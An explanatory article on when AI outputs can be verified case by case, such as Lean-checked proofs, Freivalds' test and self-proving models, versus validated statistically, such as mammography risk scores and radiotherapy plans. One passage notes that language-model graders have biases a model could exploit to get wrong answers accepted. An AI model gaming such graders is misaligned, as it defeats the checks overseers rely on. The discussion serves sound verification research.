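# When AI outputs can be checked case by case and when only statistically

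## What is the difference between checking an output and validating a system?

Evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives right answers comes mainly in two forms. In a *per-case check*, someone tests one output and accepts or rejects it before using it. *Population-level validation* estimates how often a system is right, or what effect it has, over many cases. Mathematicians and programmers rely mostly on per-case checks, while doctors and drug regulators rely mostly on population-level validation. AI systems now produce work for all of these groups.

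### A proof and a risk score

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had made the proof with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. No readable paper came with it, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, without needing to know how often Claude's earlier proofs had been right. They had "full confidence" in it, according to the announcement quoted in *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (Slashdot, 2026).

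The medical example is Allix5, a program from the company Clairity that analyses a screening mammogram from a woman with no known breast cancer and returns the probability that she will be diagnosed with it within five years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed its sale in May 2025. Suppose the program returns 3% for one woman. No examination of her that day can show whether 3% is right, and waiting does not help much either, because if she is still healthy after five years, that is consistent with a risk of 1% or 20% as well as 3%.

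The FDA's order therefore requires evidence about groups. The manufacturer must run the program on mammograms from a representative set of patients, separate from the ones used in development, and establish which women developed cancer in the period. It must show discrimination, meaning that women who develop cancer tend to get higher scores than women who do not, and calibration, meaning that about 3% of women with a score near 3% develop cancer. The order also requires results by study site, demographic group and imaging machine, and monitoring once the product is on the market.

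A system can do well in validation and still be wrong in a particular case. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He has read that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. If his question resembles the benchmark questions and he has no other relevant information, he can reasonably put the chance that 42 is right at 90%. But the model's benchmark score would be the same if 42 were wrong, so it doesn't verify the answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) makes a similar point about diagnosis, that population figures inform an estimate for one patient but cannot make it certain.

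Two systems can pass the same validation and still disagree about the same person. *QRISK3* is a model that British doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* (2019) compared it with a version that also allowed for differences between clinical sites, using data from 3.6 million patients. The two were equivalent in discrimination and calibration. But among patients whose risk was 10% according to QRISK3, the other version's estimates ranged from 7.2% to 13.7% for 95% of them.

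Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, found something similar with four AI risk scores on 112,621 British mammograms. The two best algorithms performed almost equally well. When each flagged the 4% of women it scored highest, one caught 241 of the 1,225 future cancers and the other caught 236. But the groups of women flagged by the four algorithms only partly overlapped, and many of the cancers caught were flagged by only one algorithm.

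Even with a perfectly calibrated score, an individual's outcome remains uncertain. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose estimated five-year risk of death is 0.3. A doctor can tell the patient that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model predicts that 70 will be alive after five years and 30 will not. The doctor cannot say which group the patient will be in.

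### Specifications, reference standards and two ways to be wrong

A per-case check needs a *specification*, the stated condition that an output must meet to count as correct. For Alpöge's proof, the specification is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. The check covers only what the specification states. For example, John Cook's essay *Automation and Validation* (2025) describes aircraft collision avoidance software that came with a formal proof of correctness. The proof assumed that both objects fly at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, and Cook remarks that collision avoidance would be unnecessary if that were always true.

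Population-level validation needs a *reference standard*, the best available judgement of whether an output was right. It may be a biopsy, an expert panel's verdict, or a later outcome, such as the diagnoses in the five years after a mammogram. It usually costs too much or arrives too late to use on every output, so evaluators apply it to a sample and generalize the result to other cases.

When every output is either right or wrong, validation measures the system's error rate, *e*, which is the share of its outputs that are wrong. A check has two error rates. Its false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Computer scientists call a check *sound* if it accepts no wrong outputs (*a* = 0) and *complete* if it rejects no right ones (*r* = 0).

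Amit and colleagues use a stricter version, from the theory of interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier that an answer is right. Completeness there requires that some honest prover can get the verifier to accept the right answer to every question. Soundness requires that for every prover, every question and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, the soundness error. This bound holds for each wrong output separately, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has studied the verifier's design. The rate *a* is an average over the wrong outputs that a particular system produces, so it can never exceed *s*, whichever system that is. Amit and colleagues also want the verifier to be more efficient than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the work itself.

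### Proving a system right on every input

A third kind of evidence is a proof that the system meets its specification on every input, which makes checks on single outputs unnecessary. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes such a system, CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into machine instructions. It comes with a machine-checked proof that whenever it produces a translation, the translation behaves as the source code prescribes. The theorem allows the compiler to give up and report an error. As Leroy points out, a compiler that gave up on every program would also satisfy the theorem. Ordinary testing is therefore still needed to find out how often CompCert succeeds on the programs people care about.

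Such proofs are rarely feasible for large AI models, partly because there are so many possible inputs. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) consider a verifier that can only query a language model from outside. In the worst case, the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are about 10^47 possible inputs of ten tokens.

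Some tools avoid this by analysing the network's internal structure and reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once. They work on a small scale, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. The largest network in that year's contest had 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while large language models have billions. One benchmark used vision transformers, image classifiers that share their basic design with language models, and the team that proposed it had to shrink them to two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters.

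The properties were often modest as well. For these transformers, the tools had to prove that changing the pixels of one given picture by at most 1/255 of their range could not change the label. Such a proof concerns the stability of labels more than their correctness, and the two networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. For a chatbot, the difficulty arises before any proof can be attempted, because nobody has a formal specification of a right reply to every possible question.

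### How far a check lowers the error rate

Most systems lack such a proof, so it matters how much a per-case check can do. For example, a system might produce 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and the check might have a = 1% and r = 5%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Wrong outputs | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 9,406 | 594 | 10,000 |

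One wrong output passes, so the error rate among accepted outputs falls from 1% to 1 in 9,406, or about 0.011%. The check also rejects 594 outputs, five-sixths of which were right, and someone has to redo them, review them or do without them.

The general formula is

P(wrong given accepted) = ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − r))

where ea is the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted, and (1 − e)(1 − r) is the share that are right and accepted.

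The error rate among accepted outputs depends on the system as well as on the check, so a low *a* does not justify using the check with just any system. Cook suggests that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if people had a way to identify the other 10%. With the check above, such a system would have an error rate of about 0.12% among accepted outputs. The rate would be about 1% for a system that is wrong half the time and almost 9% for one that is wrong 90% of the time.

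When the check accepts an output, the odds that the output is wrong are multiplied by a / (1 − r), which is about 1/95 in the example. A check that accepted 95% of all outputs, whether right or wrong, would also have r = 5%, but its factor would be 1, so accepting an output would not change the odds that it is wrong.

Stricter checking usually lowers *a* but worsens *r*. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions a language model round by round, rejects its claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Each extra round makes the person more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one.

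A good check also produces evidence about the system. Amit and colleagues show that if a verifier with soundness error *s* accepts a share β of a model's outputs, then at least β − s of the outputs are right. If the check in the example had come with a proven s of 1%, its acceptance rate of 94.06% would have implied that at least 93.06% of the outputs were right, ignoring sampling error. The true share was 99%, so the bound is loose, but it can be calculated without knowing any of the right answers.

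### One output, several claims

Most outputs contain several claims, some of which may be open to a per-case check while others are not, so the arithmetic simplifies when it treats an output as either right or wrong. The FDA's order covers both kinds of claim. Besides the studies of groups, it requires data showing that the software ensures each image is adequate for processing, which can be checked one image at a time. In the study by Rothwell and colleagues, the four algorithms at first failed to process between 0% and 0.99% of the mammograms. The researchers could find these failures, look for causes and rerun many of the images, whereas a misleadingly low score for one woman would not show up as a failure.

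Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule. An organiser can test the claim that it has no conflicts by comparing its entries with fixed records of what speakers and rooms require. The paper's model does not cover whether the programme makes for a good conference, because it leaves out statements that have no definite truth value. The same approach works on prose. Zhang and colleagues cite FActScore, which splits a generated text into single facts and compares each with a knowledge source.

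The Riemann proof is a mixture too. Torres lists four questions behind the Lean community's checks. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the hypothesis in ordinary mathematics? Does the code compile? Is the theorem that it proves really the one it states? And does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel, Lean's core program for checking proofs? The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted them eight days before the community certified the proof. A computer can answer the second and third questions. The first needs people who understand the mathematics, because a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) stresses.

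### Where a check's own error rates come from

The worked example assumed values for *a* and *r*. In practice someone has to measure them, usually by running the check on outputs that a reference standard has already sorted into right and wrong, and counting the check's mistakes. This is population-level validation of the check itself. A measured *a* of 1% is an average over the errors in the trial, and a new system may make different kinds of errors. If half of those got past the check, the error rate among accepted outputs in the example would be about 0.53% instead of 0.011%, so the check would reduce the original 1% error rate by slightly less than half.

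Zhang and colleagues object that when language models grade other models' answers, researchers judge the graders by their average performance, which can hide systematic failures. For instance, the graders agree well with human preferences overall, but they favour answers based on position, length and whether they wrote the answer themselves. A model that exploited such a bias would get wrong answers accepted far more often than the average suggests.

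A proof of soundness removes this dependence on past cases. Amit and colleagues envisage a verifier that people write by hand and prove, from its specification, to have a small soundness error. Sometimes the proof takes only a line. If the conference organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it correctly, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, however the model produced it. With 200 requirements, that lower bound is only 0.5%, so a single pass is weak evidence, but the bound holds for this schedule and needs no data on earlier ones.

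Leroy applies the idea to compilers. Engineers can leave a compiler unproved and run a second program, a validator, that compares each translation with its source. The validator may also have faults, but if someone proves that it accepts only faithful translations, the two programs together give as strong a guarantee as a fully proved compiler. This approach is worthwhile when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. However, no algorithm can decide in general whether a translation is faithful, so the validator, which must reject any translation it cannot verify, will reject some correct ones.

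## How can one output be shown to be right without trusting the system that made it?

A translation validator of the kind Leroy describes can check a compiler's output whether the compiler was built carefully or maliciously. Many other checks also work regardless of what produced the output. They are most useful when they take much less work than producing the output again.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

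Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. This difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get larger. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, a 250-digit public challenge number, using about as much computation as one processor core does in 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply their two factors in a tiny fraction of a second.

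A solution to a logical formula can also be much easier to check than to find. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)" is true if x and z are true and y is false, which a reader can confirm by checking each bracket. A formula with 300 variables has about 10^90 possible assignments of true and false. Good solvers avoid trying most of them, but the search can still take very long. Checking one assignment takes a single pass through the formula.

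Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. The factors and the assignment above are certificates. The certificate's length and the time to check it must be polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists have long believed that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

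The definition doesn't guarantee a short certificate for "no" answers. If a formula has no satisfying assignment, there is no known kind of certificate that is always short. A solver can record its reasoning as a proof, but the proof may be enormous. When Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle a question about Pythagorean triples in 2016, the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

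### Freivalds' test

A check can become much cheaper if it is allowed a small chance of error. Suppose a system multiplies two matrices A and B, each a grid of n × n numbers, and returns a matrix C. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test of whether AB = C:

1. Flip a coin for each of the n entries of a vector v, and set the entry to 0 or 1 accordingly.
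2. Multiply B by v, and then A by the result.
3. Multiply C by v.
4. Accept if steps 2 and 3 gave the same vector, and reject otherwise.

Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, and each product takes n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

If C is right, both sides are equal for every v, so the test never rejects a right product (*r* = 0). If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The test accepts only if every entry of Dv is zero. Suppose the checker flips the coin for column j last, and the other coins have already contributed a total of t to entry i of Dv. That entry is t if the last coin gives 0 and t + d if it gives 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one is zero, and the test rejects C with probability at least 1/2.

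For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the system returns 51 instead of 50. With v = (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the test rejects the output. With v = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the test misses the error. The test catches this error with two of the four possible vectors.

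A checker that runs 20 independent rounds and accepts only if all of them pass will accept a wrong product with probability at most (1/2)^20, which is less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, the 20 rounds take only about 1/170 of the computation of the full multiplication. A spot check that recomputed randomly chosen entries of C would be far less likely to catch a single wrong entry. With the computation needed for one round, it could recompute 30,000 of the 100 million entries, so it would find the error with probability 0.03%.

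The probability in this guarantee comes only from the checker's coin flips. Unlike a benchmark score, Freivalds' bound therefore holds for every A, B and C, including matrices an adversary chose to defeat the test. But the adversary must commit to C before the checker flips the coins. If the adversary knew that v would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C without being caught. The arithmetic must also be exact, because a checker that tolerates rounding differences may let small errors pass.

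Methods faster than the schoolbook one exist, but even the best possible method takes more steps than the test, by a factor that grows roughly as n^(1/4). OpenAI found a method in October 2026 that takes about n^(9/4) steps, one of the results that Aaronson lists in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's November proof, parts of it machine-checked, that no method has a lower exponent. Many mathematicians had expected the best possible method to need little more than n² steps, which would have left the test with almost no advantage on very large matrices.

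### Program checkers and certifying algorithms

Freivalds' test works for one problem, but Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave a general definition in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their *program checker* receives an input x and a program P that is supposed to solve some problem, and it may run P on other inputs. If P is right on every input, the checker must accept the answer P(x) with high probability. If P(x) is wrong, the checker must report a bug with high probability. If P(x) is right but P fails on other inputs, the checker may do either. The checker must take much less time than P, not counting its calls to P, so it cannot solve the problem again and perhaps repeat the same mistake.

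One of their examples uses graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. When P answers that two graphs are isomorphic, the checker can find the relabelling by asking P further questions, then check that the lines of the two graphs match.

When the program P answers that two graphs are not isomorphic, the checker flips a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels, and asks P whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to the first. If the two graphs are not isomorphic, a correct program will answer yes for shuffled copies of the first and no for shuffled copies of the second. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy gives no information about which one the coin picked, so P's reply matches the coin only half the time, and repeating the test will almost certainly expose the error.

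Program checkers work with ordinary programs, whereas a *certifying algorithm* does extra work to return a certificate with each answer. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher moved towards this approach in LEDA, their software library, after their program classified a graph as impossible to draw without crossing lines and someone sent them such a drawing. A certifying version has to supply either a drawing without crossings or a part of the graph that makes one impossible.

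The greatest common divisor of two numbers has an especially simple certificate. For 252 and 198, a program might return the answer 18 along with the numbers 4 and −5. The user checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of that equation, and therefore 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18.

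### What a proof assistant's kernel does

A fully detailed mathematical proof is a certificate for its theorem. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the kernel checks it. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that, for any propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" can be turned into a proof of "q and p". The part after `:=` is the proof. The second half of h, written `h.2`, proves q, and the first half, `h.1`, proves p. The angle brackets join the two into a proof of "q and p". The kernel uses fixed rules to work out what this expression proves and compares the result with the statement. If the expression were `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, it would prove "p and q", the comparison would fail, and Lean would reject the theorem.

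Authors usually leave the details to *tactics*, which are programs that construct such expressions:

```
example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
```

Lean's tactic `decide` evaluates a claim and builds a proof of it. If the claim is 1 ≠ 1, the tactic stops and reports that the proposition is false. Lean's documentation explains that bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel checks every tactic's result. The kernel also checks proofs written by an AI, so a wrong proof will fail even if the AI guessed, copied or searched at random to produce it.

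The kernel's approval is not quite enough. Authors can mark a gap with the word `sorry` or add their own axioms, so a careful reader has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem and checks that only the three standard ones appear. A hostile author could also give a library code that runs during compilation and changes how Lean interprets the statement. For this reason, the Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. In the manual's strictest procedure, someone trustworthy writes the statement separately. A tool called comparator then compiles the proof in an isolated environment and checks, outside that environment, that the exported proof proves exactly this statement.

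The kernel can have bugs as well. According to the July 2026 release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even under comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate bug in nanoda.

### Two proofs that almost nobody could read

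On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results produced by an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002. A unique game consists of variables and rules that each link two variables, where the value of one variable determines which value of the other satisfies the rule. The theorem, stated exactly in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which almost all the rules can hold at once from games in which only a tiny share can, however close those shares are to 100% and 0%.

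The proof came with a Lean version. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. The Lean version lets mathematicians rely on the theorem while they are still trying to understand why it is true.

Most of the other papers lacked one. Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. A reader therefore has to find out which statement the kernel accepted and whether it means what it is supposed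 to mean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes how they answered all four of Buzzard's questions for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem is exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the export. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal soundness proofs that assume set theory. Those proofs address the worry that a flaw in Lean's logic might let a false proof through.

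The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran many of the checks with Anthropic's Claude Code and published the files so that others could repeat them. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the export is 62 gigabytes and relies only on the three standard axioms. Con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took 28 minutes on 80.

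*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented another checker, lean4lean, as the first complete alternative to Lean's own. Lean4lean at first stopped at its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. A step limit can make a checker reject a valid proof, but it cannot make it accept a false one.

People had to read very little by comparison. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is two lines long: apart from the negative even numbers, every point where the Riemann zeta function is zero must have real part 1/2. Experts had already vetted those lines and the definitions behind them.

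Checking a proof of this size still takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Interactive proofs

The certificates described so far are fixed texts. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier can also ask the prover randomly chosen questions, as Blum and Kannan's checker does with its shuffled graphs. This makes it possible to prove claims with no known short certificate, such as the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

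The *sumcheck protocol* does this by proving that the number of satisfying assignments is zero:

1. Prover and verifier turn the formula into a polynomial g. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, for instance, and "and" becomes multiplication. With 1 for true and 0 for false, g equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others. The prover claims that the values of g on all 2^n assignments add up to 0. All arithmetic is modulo a prime number p larger than 2^n.
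2. The prover sends a polynomial h in the first variable alone, which is supposed to be the sum of g over all values of the other variables. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) equals the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number u below p and asks the prover to justify the value h(u). This is a claim of the same kind as the original, with one variable fewer.
4. After n rounds no variables remain, and the verifier calculates g at a single point to test the last claim.

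If the claimed total is false, the correct polynomial would fail in step 2, so a cheating prover has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so the prover is left with another false claim unless the random u is one of those points. The chance of this happening in any of the n rounds is at most nd/p. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 brackets, d is at most 1,000 and the chance is below 10^−80. As in Freivalds' test, the bound holds for every input and every strategy of the prover.

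Interactive proofs cover a much wider class of problems than NP. Adi Shamir proved that they exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024, *Neural Interactive Proofs*). However, the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power. An honest prover in the protocol above may have to add up 2^299 terms, which no real system can do. AI systems can therefore use interactive proofs only for tasks where an honest prover can compute its messages in reasonable time.

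### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues train a model to be the honest prover. Their *self-proving model* gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. They propose two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model learns to continue records of conversations in which a prover convinced the verifier, just as a language model learns to continue text. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model holds its own conversations with the verifier, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to acceptance. The second method needs no ready-made proofs, but it works only if the model already convinces the verifier some of the time.

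In the experiment, a small transformer with 6.7 million parameters received two whole numbers up to 10,000 and had to return their greatest common divisor, together with a certificate like the 4 and −5 above. In a variant of transcript learning, the transcripts also contained intermediate steps of the calculation.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
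| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The verifier never accepts a wrong divisor, so all the proved answers were right. After plain transcript learning, about 39% of the right answers lacked a valid proof, and adding the intermediate steps reduced this to about 2%. Learning to prove its answers made the model slightly less accurate. But users of the most accurate model cannot tell which 0.2% of its answers are wrong. With the model trained on intermediate steps, they can discard the 3.3% of answers that lack a proof and know that the rest are right.

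The task was easy, since Euclid's method already finds greatest common divisors, with certificates, every time. The experiment shows only that a model can learn to produce proofs along with its answers. The paper's theory does not guarantee that this will work for harder tasks. Its convergence bound for transcript learning assumes that the training problem is convex (roughly, that it has no misleading local optima), and training real neural networks does not satisfy this assumption.

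The conference version is titled *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, after the difference between the two guarantees. Soundness depends only on the verifier, so it holds for every input, whatever the model has learned. Completeness depends on the model, which learned from examples and will fail on some inputs, so at most it can be shown to succeed with high probability on inputs from a given distribution. If users enter much larger numbers, the model may prove far fewer of its answers, but the verifier will still not accept a wrong answer.

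This requires a verifier that somebody has designed and proved sound for the task. Hammond and Adam-Day consider tasks where that is impractical, such as checking code against a description in ordinary English. They train the verifier too, a neural network, on labelled examples, and compare several ways for it to interact with one or more provers, including debate. Their verifier can handle tasks without a formal specification, but its soundness has to be measured on examples, like the accuracy of any other trained model.

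### Proofs about the model

A *proof of inference* shows that a particular model, run on a particular input, produced a particular output. Customers can use one to check that a company isn't quietly running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The proof doesn't show that the output is right, because it is just as valid when the model's calculation leads to a wrong answer. It can still be useful alongside population-level validation, because a benchmark score or clinical trial of one model is little evidence about an output that came from another.

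Full cryptographic proofs of inference cover every step of the calculation and are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a language model with up to 13 billion parameters, and proposes a spot check that takes the server milliseconds. The server first commits to all the intermediate values in the network, so it cannot change them later. The client picks one output value at random and recomputes it from the values and weights that feed into it. The client then picks one of those values and repeats the check, working back until it reaches the input.

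In their experiments, the test always detected a substituted model that behaved very differently, and the forgeries they tried failed. But they only conjecture that forging is hard in general, so the guarantee is weaker than that of Freivalds' test, where a proof covers every possible adversary.

Other proofs show that a component is right on all its inputs, and these can reveal faults that testing would probably miss. For example, 5,000 random tests have a 95% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in 100,000. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) built a layer that works beside a language model and answers questions about family trees, such as whether one person is another's ancestor. Each trained layer amounts to a finite table, so two finite checks of its weights can decide whether it is right on inputs of every size.

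The checks proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task were correct for family trees of any size in which nobody is their own ancestor, although the training examples contained at most 16 statements each. Lean confirmed nine of the proofs. The proofs cover only the layer and don't check whether the language model read each sentence correctly. If the model misreads "mother" as "daughter", the layer will combine the facts correctly and still return a wrong answer.

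## What does recalculating the dose check in an AI-made radiotherapy plan?

A radiotherapy plan specifies the beams that will treat a patient's tumour. A second program can recompute the dose these beams will deliver to each part of the body, but it uses the same scan and the same outlines of the tumour and organs (*contours*) as the program that made the plan. If the contour of the tumour is wrong, both programs can calculate the same dose even though part of the tumour gets too little.

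### One patient's plan, step by step

A common prescription for cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth, is 70 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) to the tumour and 54.25 Gy to the lymph nodes where it may have spread, divided over 35 sessions. The salivary glands, spinal cord and brainstem are close by, and too much radiation can leave the patient with a dry mouth or trouble swallowing. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) describes uses of AI at nearly every step of the treatment.

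| Step | What AI can produce | Possible check for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | A synthetic scan, made from another image | Comparison with a real scan, if there is one |
| Contours | Outlines of organs and sometimes of the tumour | Review by a clinician |
| Dose prediction | A map of the dose a good plan should give | Comparison with another prediction or a manual plan |
| Deliverable plan | Beam settings, often with help from conventional software | Dose goals and independent recalculation |
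| Delivery | Warnings of machine faults | Measurement before treatment, and the machine's log files |

The third and fourth steps are closely linked. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a neural network uses the contours to predict a dose for every small cube of tissue. A conventional optimiser then spends about half an hour looking for beam settings that come close to this prediction, and a conventional algorithm calculates the dose those settings produce.

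If the network predicts a needlessly high dose to a salivary gland, the patient may get a worse plan than necessary, but the conventional software can still calculate that plan's dose correctly. Recalculating the dose therefore mostly tests that software, and it doesn't show whether a better plan was possible.

### How gamma analysis compares two doses

For an independent recalculation, staff send the scan, the contours and the beam settings to a second program, which has its own model of the treatment machine. This program often uses a *Monte Carlo* method, which simulates the random paths of many particles through the body and adds up the energy they deposit. Many planning systems use a faster approximation, so the two programs are less likely to make the same calculation error.

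Subtracting one dose from the other at each point would produce many false alarms. At the edge of a tumour the dose falls steeply, so a harmless shift of a millimetre can look like a large error. *Gamma analysis*, which Daniel Low and colleagues introduced in 1998, allows for small differences in position as well as in dose. For each point p, it calculates

γ(p) = min over q of √[ (|p − q| / Δd)² + ((D₂(q) − D₁(p)) / ΔD)² ]

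where D₁(p) is the planned dose at p, D₂(q) is the recalculated dose at a point q, Δd is the allowed distance and ΔD is the allowed difference in dose. The point passes if γ is at most 1.

For example, suppose the highest dose in the plan is 70 Gy and the clinic uses a criterion of 2% and 2 mm, so ΔD is 1.4 Gy and Δd is 2 mm. At a point near the edge of the tumour, the planned dose is 60 Gy and the recalculated dose is 62.1 Gy. Comparing the doses at that point alone gives 2.1/1.4 = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1. But 1 mm further out, the recalculated dose is 60.7 Gy, which is 0.7 Gy above the planned dose. This gives √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so the point passes. In the middle of the tumour, the dose hardly changes over several millimetres, so the same 2.1 Gy difference would still give about 1.5 and the point would fail.

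The clinic then counts the share of points that pass, leaving out regions with very little dose, and accepts the plan if this pass rate is high enough, for example 95%. A plan can pass despite important errors. The 5% of points that fail might include the whole of a small tumour, and if the recalculated dose were lower everywhere by 1.9% of the maximum, every point would pass. A clinic can also compare the doses to particular structures, such as the dose that at least 95% of the tumour receives.

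### How many planted errors the checks find

*Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation for head and neck treatment plans* (Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues, 2023) tested these checks on 30 clinical plans and 30 altered versions. The altered plans had wrong tissue densities, the wrong type of beam, or small faults in the planning system's model of the machine. Each alteration changed at least one relevant dose by 2% or more.

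The researchers recalculated every plan with a Monte Carlo program. They also measured the dose in a phantom, a dummy with radiation detectors that takes the patient's place. For each check, they chose the threshold that best separated the good plans from the altered ones.

| Check | Altered plans accepted (*a*) | Good plans rejected (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, gamma 2%/2 mm | 16 of 30 (53%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
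| Recalculation, doses to the target | 4 of 30 (13%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Phantom measurement, gamma 2%/2 mm | 7 of 30 (23%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Passing the gamma test after recalculation multiplies the odds that a plan contains such an error by a / (1 − r), or about 0.55, so a pass is weak evidence that the plan is free of one. The factor for the comparison of target doses is 0.19. If 1% of a clinic's plans had errors like these, that comparison would reduce the rate among accepted plans to about 0.19%, but staff would have to recheck nearly a third of the good plans.

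The researchers chose the thresholds on the same 60 plans, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. They also tried the thresholds on seven newly altered plans. The gamma test after recalculation missed five of the seven errors, the phantom measurement missed three, and the comparison of target doses missed one.

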